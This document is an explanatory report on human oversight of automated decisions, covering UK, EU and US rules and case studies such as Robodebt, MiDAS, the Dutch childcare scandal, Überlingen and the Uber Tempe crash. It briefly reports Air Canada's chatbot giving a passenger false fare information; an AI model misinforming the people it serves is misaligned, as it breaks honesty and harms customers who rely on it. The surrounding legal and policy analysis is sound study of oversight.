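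The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions about job applicants, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that several did not realise or acknowledge this. Others had people review applications, but Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* notes that the reviews were often inconsistent or superficial.

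The tests are not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Technology* schedules the finished guidance for "Winter 2026". On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which Arnold & Porter expect to become its benchmark for good practice. Fines for breaking the underlying law can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

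All five tests concern the reviewer's powers, knowledge and conduct, not results, so a reviewer could pass every one and still introduce more errors than they correct. A regulator could partly address this by asking for the results of planted-error tests along with the training records.

Under the British rules, the special safeguards no longer apply once a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful. A customer refused by a qualified but mistaken analyst may therefore have weaker rights under these articles than one refused by software alone.

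### The duty to inquire

An older rule may fill some of that gap for public bodies. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that officials who rely on AI advice have a legal duty to find out whether the system is reliable.

The duty comes from a dispute about schools in the 1970s. Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. It then had little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's plan unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the earlier plan. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock examined whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat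 but had not established whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

Huq applies the same reasoning to software. Suppose a housing officer receives a score that rates an applicant as likely to fall behind on rent. The officer may know the applicant's circumstances well but not know whether anyone has tested the model on similar people. The more the officer relies on the score, the more the authority needs to know about how suitable and reliable the system is. Few officers could investigate the system themselves, so the authority could do it once and give them the results.

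The duty is not very demanding, however. Courts mostly let an authority decide how much to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because officials who rely heavily on a system need facts about its reliability to decide rationally.

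Huq's argument is persuasive as an extension of the principle, but the cases behind it concern schools, a royal reburial and immigration, so a court would still have to agree to apply the principle to AI. An official who had read the vendor's accuracy figures might satisfy a lenient judge. The duty binds only public authorities, so it does not protect the bank's customer.

According to Mondaq's *AI and public law*, Britain's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, sees more basic gaps in the law. The Commission says it is unsettled whether a public body may lawfully use automated decision-making for a particular statutory function.

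### What the EU's AI Act requires

The GDPR mainly concerns how an institution made a particular decision. The AI Act sets conditions much earlier, when a company builds a system and when another organisation starts using it. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" AI, which includes listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits and parts of policing, as well as safety components of regulated products such as lifts.

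Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the developer. It must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, either by building in the necessary measures or by specifying measures for the user organisation to put in place. The people overseeing it must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
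- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system safely.

The final Act keeps the draft's rule that at least two people must confirm a remote biometric match, and they must do so separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate, although these are among the areas where a false match does the most harm.

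Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system performs, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it finds a serious risk. For the listed uses, it must tell people that the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

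This division makes sense, because a developer who builds an override button cannot stop a manager from punishing those who press it. "Support" may be the most useful word in Article 26. One could reasonably argue that an overseer with two minutes per case lacks it, though the Act sets no minimum time. Article 14's requirement for awareness of automation bias is weaker, because reviewers often follow a system even when they know it can fail.

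Neither article generally requires a person to make the final decision in each case. A lender could let software settle most applications while staff monitor it, but it would also have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. For most of the listed uses, Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person who suffers a significant adverse effect ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so it also covers those a human made with a machine's advice.

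Most of this would not apply to the bank in the running example. The Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk but expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud, even though a false alarm can lock a customer out of her own money.

The oversight rules for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until these rules apply, the GDPR remains the main legal test in Europe of whether a decision is human.

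### Federal agencies in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules just by having an official approve it.

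Before and during use, agencies must test such a system, assess its effects and monitor it. They must also train the people who operate it and ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where feasible. People harmed by an AI-enabled decision should get timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using systems that fall short.

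This is a better starting point than "solely" because it depends on how much the output matters. Its weakness is enforcement. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memorandum is also addressed to agencies, so someone who has lost a benefit would usually have to rely on other law in court. It does not cover national security systems or private companies' own decisions about their customers.

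### The right to challenge a decision

Article 22C gives people in Britain safeguards against significant decisions made by software alone. They can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The bank's customer should be told that software froze her payment, and she should be able to explain that she is paying a deposit, reach an analyst and dispute the freeze.

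The information has to be specific enough for the customer to contest the decision. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the draft guidance calls for "decision-specific information about the actual outcome" rather than a repeat of the privacy notice. For example, "You sent a large sum to an account you had never paid" would help the customer respond, unlike "We use technology to keep you safe." According to datenschutz notizen, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company €492,000 in September 2025 for not giving meaningful reasons for automated credit card refusals.

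People must also know there is something to challenge. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warns that people are often unaware that AI affects them. The committee calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and expects some people harmed by AI to get no redress.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain free of charge for at least six months after an online platform removes their content or suspends their account. Article 20 requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A platform may therefore use software alone to take down a post, but not to reject a complaint about it. Small platforms are generally exempt from this requirement. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision does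 not bind the platform.

The word "solely" appears here too and causes the same problems. A moderator who confirms a hundred rejections an hour may satisfy the wording without giving any complaint much thought. An outside body is a useful check on this because it does not share the platform's software, targets or managers.

### What reversal rates leave out

According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or 30%. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who go to an outside body may have stronger cases than average, so the higher rate does not prove that platforms review complaints badly.

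Neither percentage is the platforms' error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose two platforms each remove 100,000 posts, and that appeals always reach the right answer. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Platform A | Platform B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong removals | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal | 20% | 20% |
| Rightly removed posts whose authors appeal | 2% | 0.2% |
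| Appeals | 3,800 | 398 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 53% | 50% |
| Wrong removals that nobody challenges | 8,000 | 800 |

Platform A makes ten times as many mistakes as the other platform, but its reversal rate is almost the same. On both platforms, four-fifths of the wrong removals stand because nobody challenges them. A low reversal rate would be no more reassuring if reviewers simply agreed with the software.

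Appeals also reveal only false positives. Someone whose payment a bank wrongly freezes has a reason to complain, but a thief whose payment goes through does not. Banks learn about some of the thefts they missed from victims' reports, but a welfare office that pays an incorrect claim has no such victim to report it. The Digital Services Act goes a little further than most appeal systems by letting someone who reported a post complain if the platform leaves it up, but someone has to notice the post first.

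An institution that judges its detector by appeals alone will therefore tend to set the threshold too high. If the bank raises the threshold so that wrongful freezes fall by half but missed frauds double, complaints about freezes will fall and the appeals team will report an improvement. To count the missed frauds, the bank needs victims' reports and random checks of the payments it let through.

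## What happens when authority is put in the wrong place

Authority is *misallocated* when the person or system that holds it lacks the information, time, competence or accountability to use it. This can happen even when an institution meets every legal requirement for human involvement. The best-documented failures fit four patterns.

| Pattern | Main case | Who held the power | What they lacked |
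| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The machine decides what a person should | Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan | Software that compared income records | Knowledge of when people had earned the money and what they had intended |
| A person decides in name only | Dutch childcare benefits | Officials who examined high-risk files | The reasons for the score and, as they understood the law, any discretion over the debt |
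| Two authorities conflict | The Überlingen air collision | An air traffic controller and an automatic warning system | A settled rule on which of them pilots should obey |
| A person answers for something they barely control | Uber's fatal test-car crash | A driver hired to watch the software | A timely warning |

A bad policy can do as much harm as badly placed authority, and the two are easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a competent official with plenty of time applying the same rules to the same people by hand. If those people would still have been harmed, changing who decides would not have prevented it.

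### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare benefits overpaid since the financial year 2010–11. The Department of Human Services devised it and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, according to the published record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry.

The department's software compared the earnings people had reported with tax office records. Australian benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a yearly total. The software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight, a method called *income averaging*.

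In an invented example, a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she has no earnings and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit, so she owes nothing. Averaging spreads her A$20,800 over the whole year, so she appears to have hidden A$800 in each of 13 fortnights, and the software calculates a debt of A$4,550. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who examined the method for the Commission, students were especially likely to be affected by this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

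Recipients had less power to gather evidence than the department, but the averaged figure stood unless they disproved it. That often meant finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, which the department had the power to obtain itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out.

Over four and a half years, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that some people went without food or died by suicide as a result. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of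 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019.

In July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Its 57 recommendations included creating a body to monitor automated decisions and restoring a six-year limit on recovering debts, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. In a sealed chapter, the commission also referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. About 125,000 people are due to share A$475 million from a class action settlement before the end of 2026, an average of A$3,800 each.

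The policy was at fault, because an official who averaged incomes by hand would have produced the same false debts. The law required the department to use actual fortnightly earnings, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan did not fit the legislation. But automating the work affected how many people the policy reached. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and by late 2016 the system was sending roughly 20,000 letters a week. A staff member who had to ask the student's employer for her payslips would probably have dropped the case. The staff time each check required had limited the damage, and automation removed that limit before anyone had settled whether the policy was lawful.

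### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decide whether people had lied. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules that the agency had written.

When MiDAS found a mismatch between a claim and an employer's wage records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The agency treated anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, as having committed intentional fraud. It did the same with anyone who ticked certain boxes, even if they also indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The software then sent a demand for the money, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days,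 the software intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could take money from their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account ten months later, and she did not reply. In May 2015 it found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails, but ignoring messages about a claim that had ended about a year earlier is weak evidence that she lied on it.

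Several reviews measured how often the fraud findings were wrong.

| Review | Cases | Fraud findings overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First state review, 2016 | Some of the computer's findings | 93% |
| State auditor, 2016 | Findings that claimants appealed | 92% |
| Full review, 2017 | 40,195 findings by the computer alone | 85% |
| Full review, 2017 | 22,589 findings that also involved an investigator | 44% |

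The commonly quoted 93% comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and covers only part of the caseload. The auditor's figure, which Open Minds reports in *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), is based on appeals, and people who appeal may not be typical. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the best estimate, 85%, because it covers every computer-only finding that nobody had appealed. The agency adds that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was therefore much worse at detecting fraud than at detecting overpayments.

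The last two rows of the table come close to the imagined test of an official applying the rules by hand. Findings that involved an investigator failed about half as often, though the agency may have sent investigators a different kind of case. But 44% is still a terrible failure rate, and the agency's method of averaging wages explains much of it. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the findings with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, according to its earlier announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice, which was Robodebt's mistake over a shorter period. Reversals for all other reasons make up only about 13% of the reviewed cases.

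A different division of tasks would have spared many people, and a different policy would have spared many of the rest. The consulting firm CSG had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. Under its plan, however, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the software. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. The experiments on automation bias described earlier suggest that examiners under such pressure would have confirmed many bad findings. The legal scholar Gilman calls the underlying attitude a "fraud-first presumption", and examiners can act on it as easily as software can.

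The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that many victims had by then lost homes or gone bankrupt. A further $20 million settlement in January 2024 covered only about 3,000 victims. The Michigan Supreme Court had limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

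Holding individuals responsible proved harder. In 2023, a federal appeals court granted immunity to two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (reproduced on FindLaw). The four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate.

### Assessors without an override

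Australia is having a related argument about home care for older people. Human assessors collect information, and software called the Integrated Assessment Tool determines each person's level of care and priority. The assessors have had no power to override the software since 1 November 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably, EconoTimes reports in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not change a result even when they thought it was clinically inappropriate. Aged Care Guide notes that the department did not trial the algorithm before introducing it. Of the 224 reviews decided on the merits, 132 (59%) changed the result, though this is not the tool's overall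 error rate.

A member of the government's own aged care advisory panel has compared the tool to Robodebt, but this problem is simpler to fix. Nobody objects to giving care according to need, and assessors already have the relevant information, so letting them override the tool again should help. The Senate has voted for a bill to do this, as Aged Care Insite reports in *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The bill lets assessors correct the tool only when it has underestimated someone's needs. This protects frail people from the worse error, but it also means every override will raise costs, which could put pressure on assessors to make few of them. The government instead expects to offer a review in exceptional circumstances from January 2027.

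### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents must later account for what they spent. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that those officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. They knew only that the model had rated it high-risk, which made it harder to review the case impartially.

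One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority judged this discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

The rule on repayment did the greatest damage. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the cost of care, the tax authority reclaimed the whole benefit. In a hypothetical case, care costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents must pay the other €2,000. If they have proof of paying just €1,800 of that, a proportionate rule would reclaim about €167, but the tax authority's rule would reclaim all €10,000. If the authority also decided that parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, it could refuse them an affordable payment plan.

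In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The report concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

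A better division of authority between software and officials would mainly have changed which families were harmed, rather than how badly each was harmed. If the tax authority had picked families by lottery, it would have ended the discrimination in selection but still ruined many of those it picked. People also chose some of the victims without using the model. In one of the best-known episodes, an anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency.

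The officials may have had more discretion than they thought. For years the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed itself and held that the tax authority could reclaim a proportionate amount, although parliament had not changed the law. Before that ruling, parents could appeal to independent judges, but this did little to help them because the judges read the law as harshly as the officials did. Parliament added a hardship clause in 2020.

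### The Überlingen collision

A benefits agency has weeks to resolve a conflict between a person's judgment and a machine's output, and even the OpenAI staff who reportedly disagreed over the Tumbler Ridge account had time to argue, but pilots may have only seconds.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and his main phone line. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

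Seconds later, the collision-avoidance system on each plane, known as TCAS, intervened. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by radio, and the units in two converging planes coordinate to give opposite instructions. The Tupolev's crew was told to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller could not see these instructions. The Tupolev's crew obeyed him while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and the planes collided about half a minute later. All 71 people on the two planes died, including 52 children.

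Either authority alone would probably have kept the planes apart.

| The Tupolev follows | The Boeing follows | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS, and climbs | TCAS, and descends | They separate |
| The controller, and descends | The controller, who has given it no new instruction, and stays level | The Tupolev passes roughly 1,000 feet below |
| The controller, and descends | TCAS, and descends | They collide |

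German investigators reported in 2004 that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an extra. There had been a warning seventeen months before the Tupolev's collision, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's mistaken order instead of TCAS. The violent manoeuvre to avoid impact injured about 100 people.

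The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets flight standards, changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre opposite to the instruction. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

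Überlingen is the clearest of these cases in which a different allocation of authority would have prevented the harm. Everyone agreed on the aim, and a settled rule on whether pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system or the controller would have taken very little to establish. Better staffing might also have prevented it, since a second controller would have had a good chance of noticing the planes earlier.

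There are good reasons to give TCAS precedence that did not apply to MiDAS. TCAS has more current information than the controller, it has already coordinated with the other aircraft, and a false alarm usually causes only a needless climb. Its authority also ends as soon as the planes are clear of each other.

### The moral crumple zone

A man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision killed the controller in 2004. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company, including managers, over the collision. The court held people other than the controller responsible, which does not always happen after an accident with an automated system.

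Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The standard recent example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber was testing a self-driving car with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary, and the car killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the sequence of events from the official investigation.

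| Time before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 minutes | The car had been driving itself since this point, with nothing for the driver to do |
| 6 seconds | The driver looked down, allegedly at her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected the pedestrian, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other" |
| 1.5 seconds | It first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | It warned the driver |
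| 0.02 seconds | The driver took the wheel |

Nobody can react usefully to a warning that comes a fifth of a second before impact. US accident investigators found that Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid responding to false alarms. With that delay, Uber rather than the driver chose which errors mattered more. Uber had also recently reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one.

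Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family, so Chiodo and colleagues go slightly too far when they complain that the law did not hold it accountable in any way. The driver was also at fault, since someone watching the road would probably have seen the pedestrian in time to brake. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one.

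Dividing the tasks differently would have made the crash less likely. Uber could have kept the second employee, or had the software sound an alert when it first failed to identify an object in the road, which would have given the driver about five seconds' warning. The policy decision to test such immature software on public roads with so little protection was also at fault.

### How much control a person has

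Chiodo and colleagues try to define human control more exactly with a tool from the theory of computation. An *oracle machine* is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. In their model the software is the machine and the person is the oracle. A question counts as real only if the answer can change which outputs are still possible, and the power to stop the process altogether does not count. The number of real questions gives three kinds of set-up. (The bank examples are invented.)

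| Set-up | Real questions | What the person can do | At the bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | None | Let the process run or stop it | The analyst watches software refuse payments and can only halt it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Determine the output | The analyst sees the finished score and releases or refuses the payment |
| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | Steer the process as it runs | The software asks whether the customer is moving house, rescores the payment and asks what it needs to know next |

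In mathematical terms, endpoint action is a *many-one reduction* of the decision to the person, in which the software prepares one question and adopts the answer. Involved interaction is a *Turing reduction*, in which the software may question the person repeatedly and compute in between.

Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions leave out human limits. Software that asks 20 yes-or-no questions could in principle replace them with a single menu of every possible combination of answers, but that menu would have 1,048,576 entries. The definitions also describe what a person could change, not whether they ever change it. The Dutch officials would count as taking an endpoint action even if they never departed from the score or the repayment rule. Real cases can also be hard to classify. Chiodo and colleagues call the Uber driver's role trivial monitoring, though she could steer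 and brake as well as stop the car.

They therefore combine the three set-ups with five places where oversight can fail: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They find failures in all five at Tempe. They prefer involved interaction because the person learns more about how the software reaches its answer, and they suggest it would have kept lenders from simply following Schufa's credit scores. This is plausible but untested, and more questions could equally tire the person more, or lead to many small contributions that never change the result.

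### Where responsibility can fairly fall

When something goes wrong, responsibility can be harder to assign if the analyst was more involved. If an analyst makes one decision at the end, a court can see what the analyst contributed. If the analyst answered fifteen questions and the software recalculated after each, there is a fuller record of how the case developed, but it may be impossible to tell which answer or calculation caused the error. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. That may be too strong, because an institution that kept every input could rerun the software with one answer changed and see whether the result changed. This test would be imperfect, though, because the analyst might then have answered the later questions differently.

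They warn against resolving such doubts by blaming the human, except in cases of deliberate malice or serious negligence. Even then, they would hold designers responsible for building in checks on what the person can do. Watching a phone at the wheel, as in the Uber case, might well fall under the exception. The exception would not cover a benefits official who followed an instruction to reclaim the full amount, or an analyst who missed a fraud because a manager allowed two minutes for each file.

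Chiodo and colleagues draw on British asbestos cases to address harm that nobody can trace to one party. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove which employer's fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. A court could similarly divide liability for a bad automated decision between the developer and the institution.

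But Parliament changed the asbestos rule within months, because proportionate shares left victims without full compensation whenever a former employer had gone out of business. The new rule let victims recover everything from any one responsible employer, who could then seek contributions from the others. This would also be fairer for the bank's customer. She could claim her whole loss from the bank, which chose the software, wrote the routing rule and set the analysts' workload, and the bank could then pursue the developer for its share.

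## Whether people should keep the final decision when the machine is more accurate

Letting people make the final decision can lead to many more errors. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues predict that people who decided every statement with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and web search would make 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than the model by itself. With the same gap, an agency that decides a million claims a year would get 34,000 more of them wrong.

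The prediction is about laypeople, so professionals might lose less accuracy or none. But wherever accuracy is lost, anyone who wants people to decide every case has to explain what benefit justifies the extra errors, and why people could not get the same benefit by setting the rules, auditing the results and hearing appeals.

### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize policymakers for often requiring a human in the loop without specifying what that person should do. They define a human in the loop as someone involved in a particular decision, and they identify nine roles the person might have. They take no position on whether people should keep the final decision, partly because they disagree with one another about it.

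| Job | At the bank | What might replace a person in every case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | Performance targets, audits, and review of selected cases |
| Resilience | Take over when the detector breaks down | Staff on call |
| Justification | Explain a refusal | A duty to give customers the reasons |
| Dignity | Treat the customer as a person | A right to contest the decision |
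| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Making the bank pay for the harm it causes |
| Stand-in | Show that the bank has done something about the risks of automation | Nothing, since the aim is to have a person there |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A built-in delay |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Interface | Help customers deal with the software | A help desk |

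Crootof and colleagues suggest most of the substitutes for correction, justification, dignity and accountability. The others follow fairly directly from how they describe the jobs.

Some of these jobs do not require the authority to make the final decision. Someone who explains a result must understand how the software reached it but doesn't need the power to overrule it, whereas someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result.

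Protecting workers' jobs is a legitimate aim, but customers or patients bear the extra errors. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals often present job protection as error correction. They want the real purpose stated openly, because if the aim is fewer errors, a better algorithm may help more than another reviewer.

### Answering for the result

The most familiar argument for leaving the final decision to people is that anyone harmed by a decision should be able to hold someone accountable. Software cannot pay compensation, lose its job or go to prison, so a person must be accountable, and therefore a person should decide.

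The last step does not follow, because a person or company can answer for a decision that no employee made. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, although the airline did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected that argument.

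Involving a person in every case can weaken accountability. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for someone who takes the blame for a system without having real power over it. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. Its captain had distrusted the error-prone new navigation system and switched it to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. Two helmsmen then missed a notice in very small type that showed which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide (he later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty) and committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on other destroyers.

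The argument supports naming someone who can change the system or switch it off. At the bank, that would be the manager responsible for the detector, because an analyst with ten minutes per file can't do either.

### Authority to use public power

A benefits agency can stop someone's payments only because the law gives it that power. The law normally gives such powers to an official or a public body, and voters can remove the politicians in charge. Nobody elected or appointed the software, so on this view an official must make each decision.

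The main objection is that lawmakers can give authority to a rule, just as they can to an official. Parliament could, for example, approve a formula for pensions and let software apply it. If a council has debated a detector's target, threshold and errors, as Green proposes, it probably has more control over the results than an official who signs 200 files a day.

That reply works less well when the law uses an open standard, such as "reasonable" or "exceptional hardship". Applying such a standard to a new situation requires interpreting it, and lawmakers have not approved the software's interpretation. Courts constantly have to interpret such standards. France bans automated decisions in its courts and limits them elsewhere in government, according to Crootof and colleagues.

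Public acceptance is a separate matter. In a 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite, people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But they cared far more about whether the institution had gathered the data for that decision or obtained it from a third party. An agency worried about legitimacy might therefore do more good by changing how it gets its data than by adding reviewers.

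### A hearing by a person

Some European lawyers regard a human decision as a matter of dignity. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave worries that automated decisions replace a person with their "data shadow". In the strong version of this argument, an important decision by software is disrespectful in itself, however accurate it is. In a weaker version, people are owed a chance to tell their story to someone who can understand and act on it.

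The strong version of the dignity argument would require a person to decide every important case. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky calls this "neo-Luddite". A more damaging objection is that errors also violate dignity. If human decisions lead an agency to accuse more innocent people of fraud, the agency has shown those people less respect, and having a reviewer look at each file for twenty seconds would do little to make up for that.

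The weaker version is more convincing, but it doesn't require a person in every case. Suppose an agency decides 1,000 claims and refuses 100. If staff hear only those 100 people before the refusals take effect, they can spend ten times as long on each hearing as they could on each file if they reviewed all 1,000. Hearing only people who ask would leave more time for each hearing, but it would miss many who are too ill, frightened or busy to ask.

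How much accuracy is worth giving up for a hearing before a human also depends on the decision. Crootof and colleagues point out that dignity gives no reason to have a human decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile. But they think it might be right to keep a human judge at the centre of criminal sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. A convicted person may reasonably want to hear the sentence and the reasons for it from someone who has listened to them.

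### Exceptions to the rule

Rules and trained models are based on cases that someone has already seen or imagined. Some later case will have a feature that nobody allowed for, and a person may notice it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that recommends a treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion will be available if needed. A doctor may know that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one.

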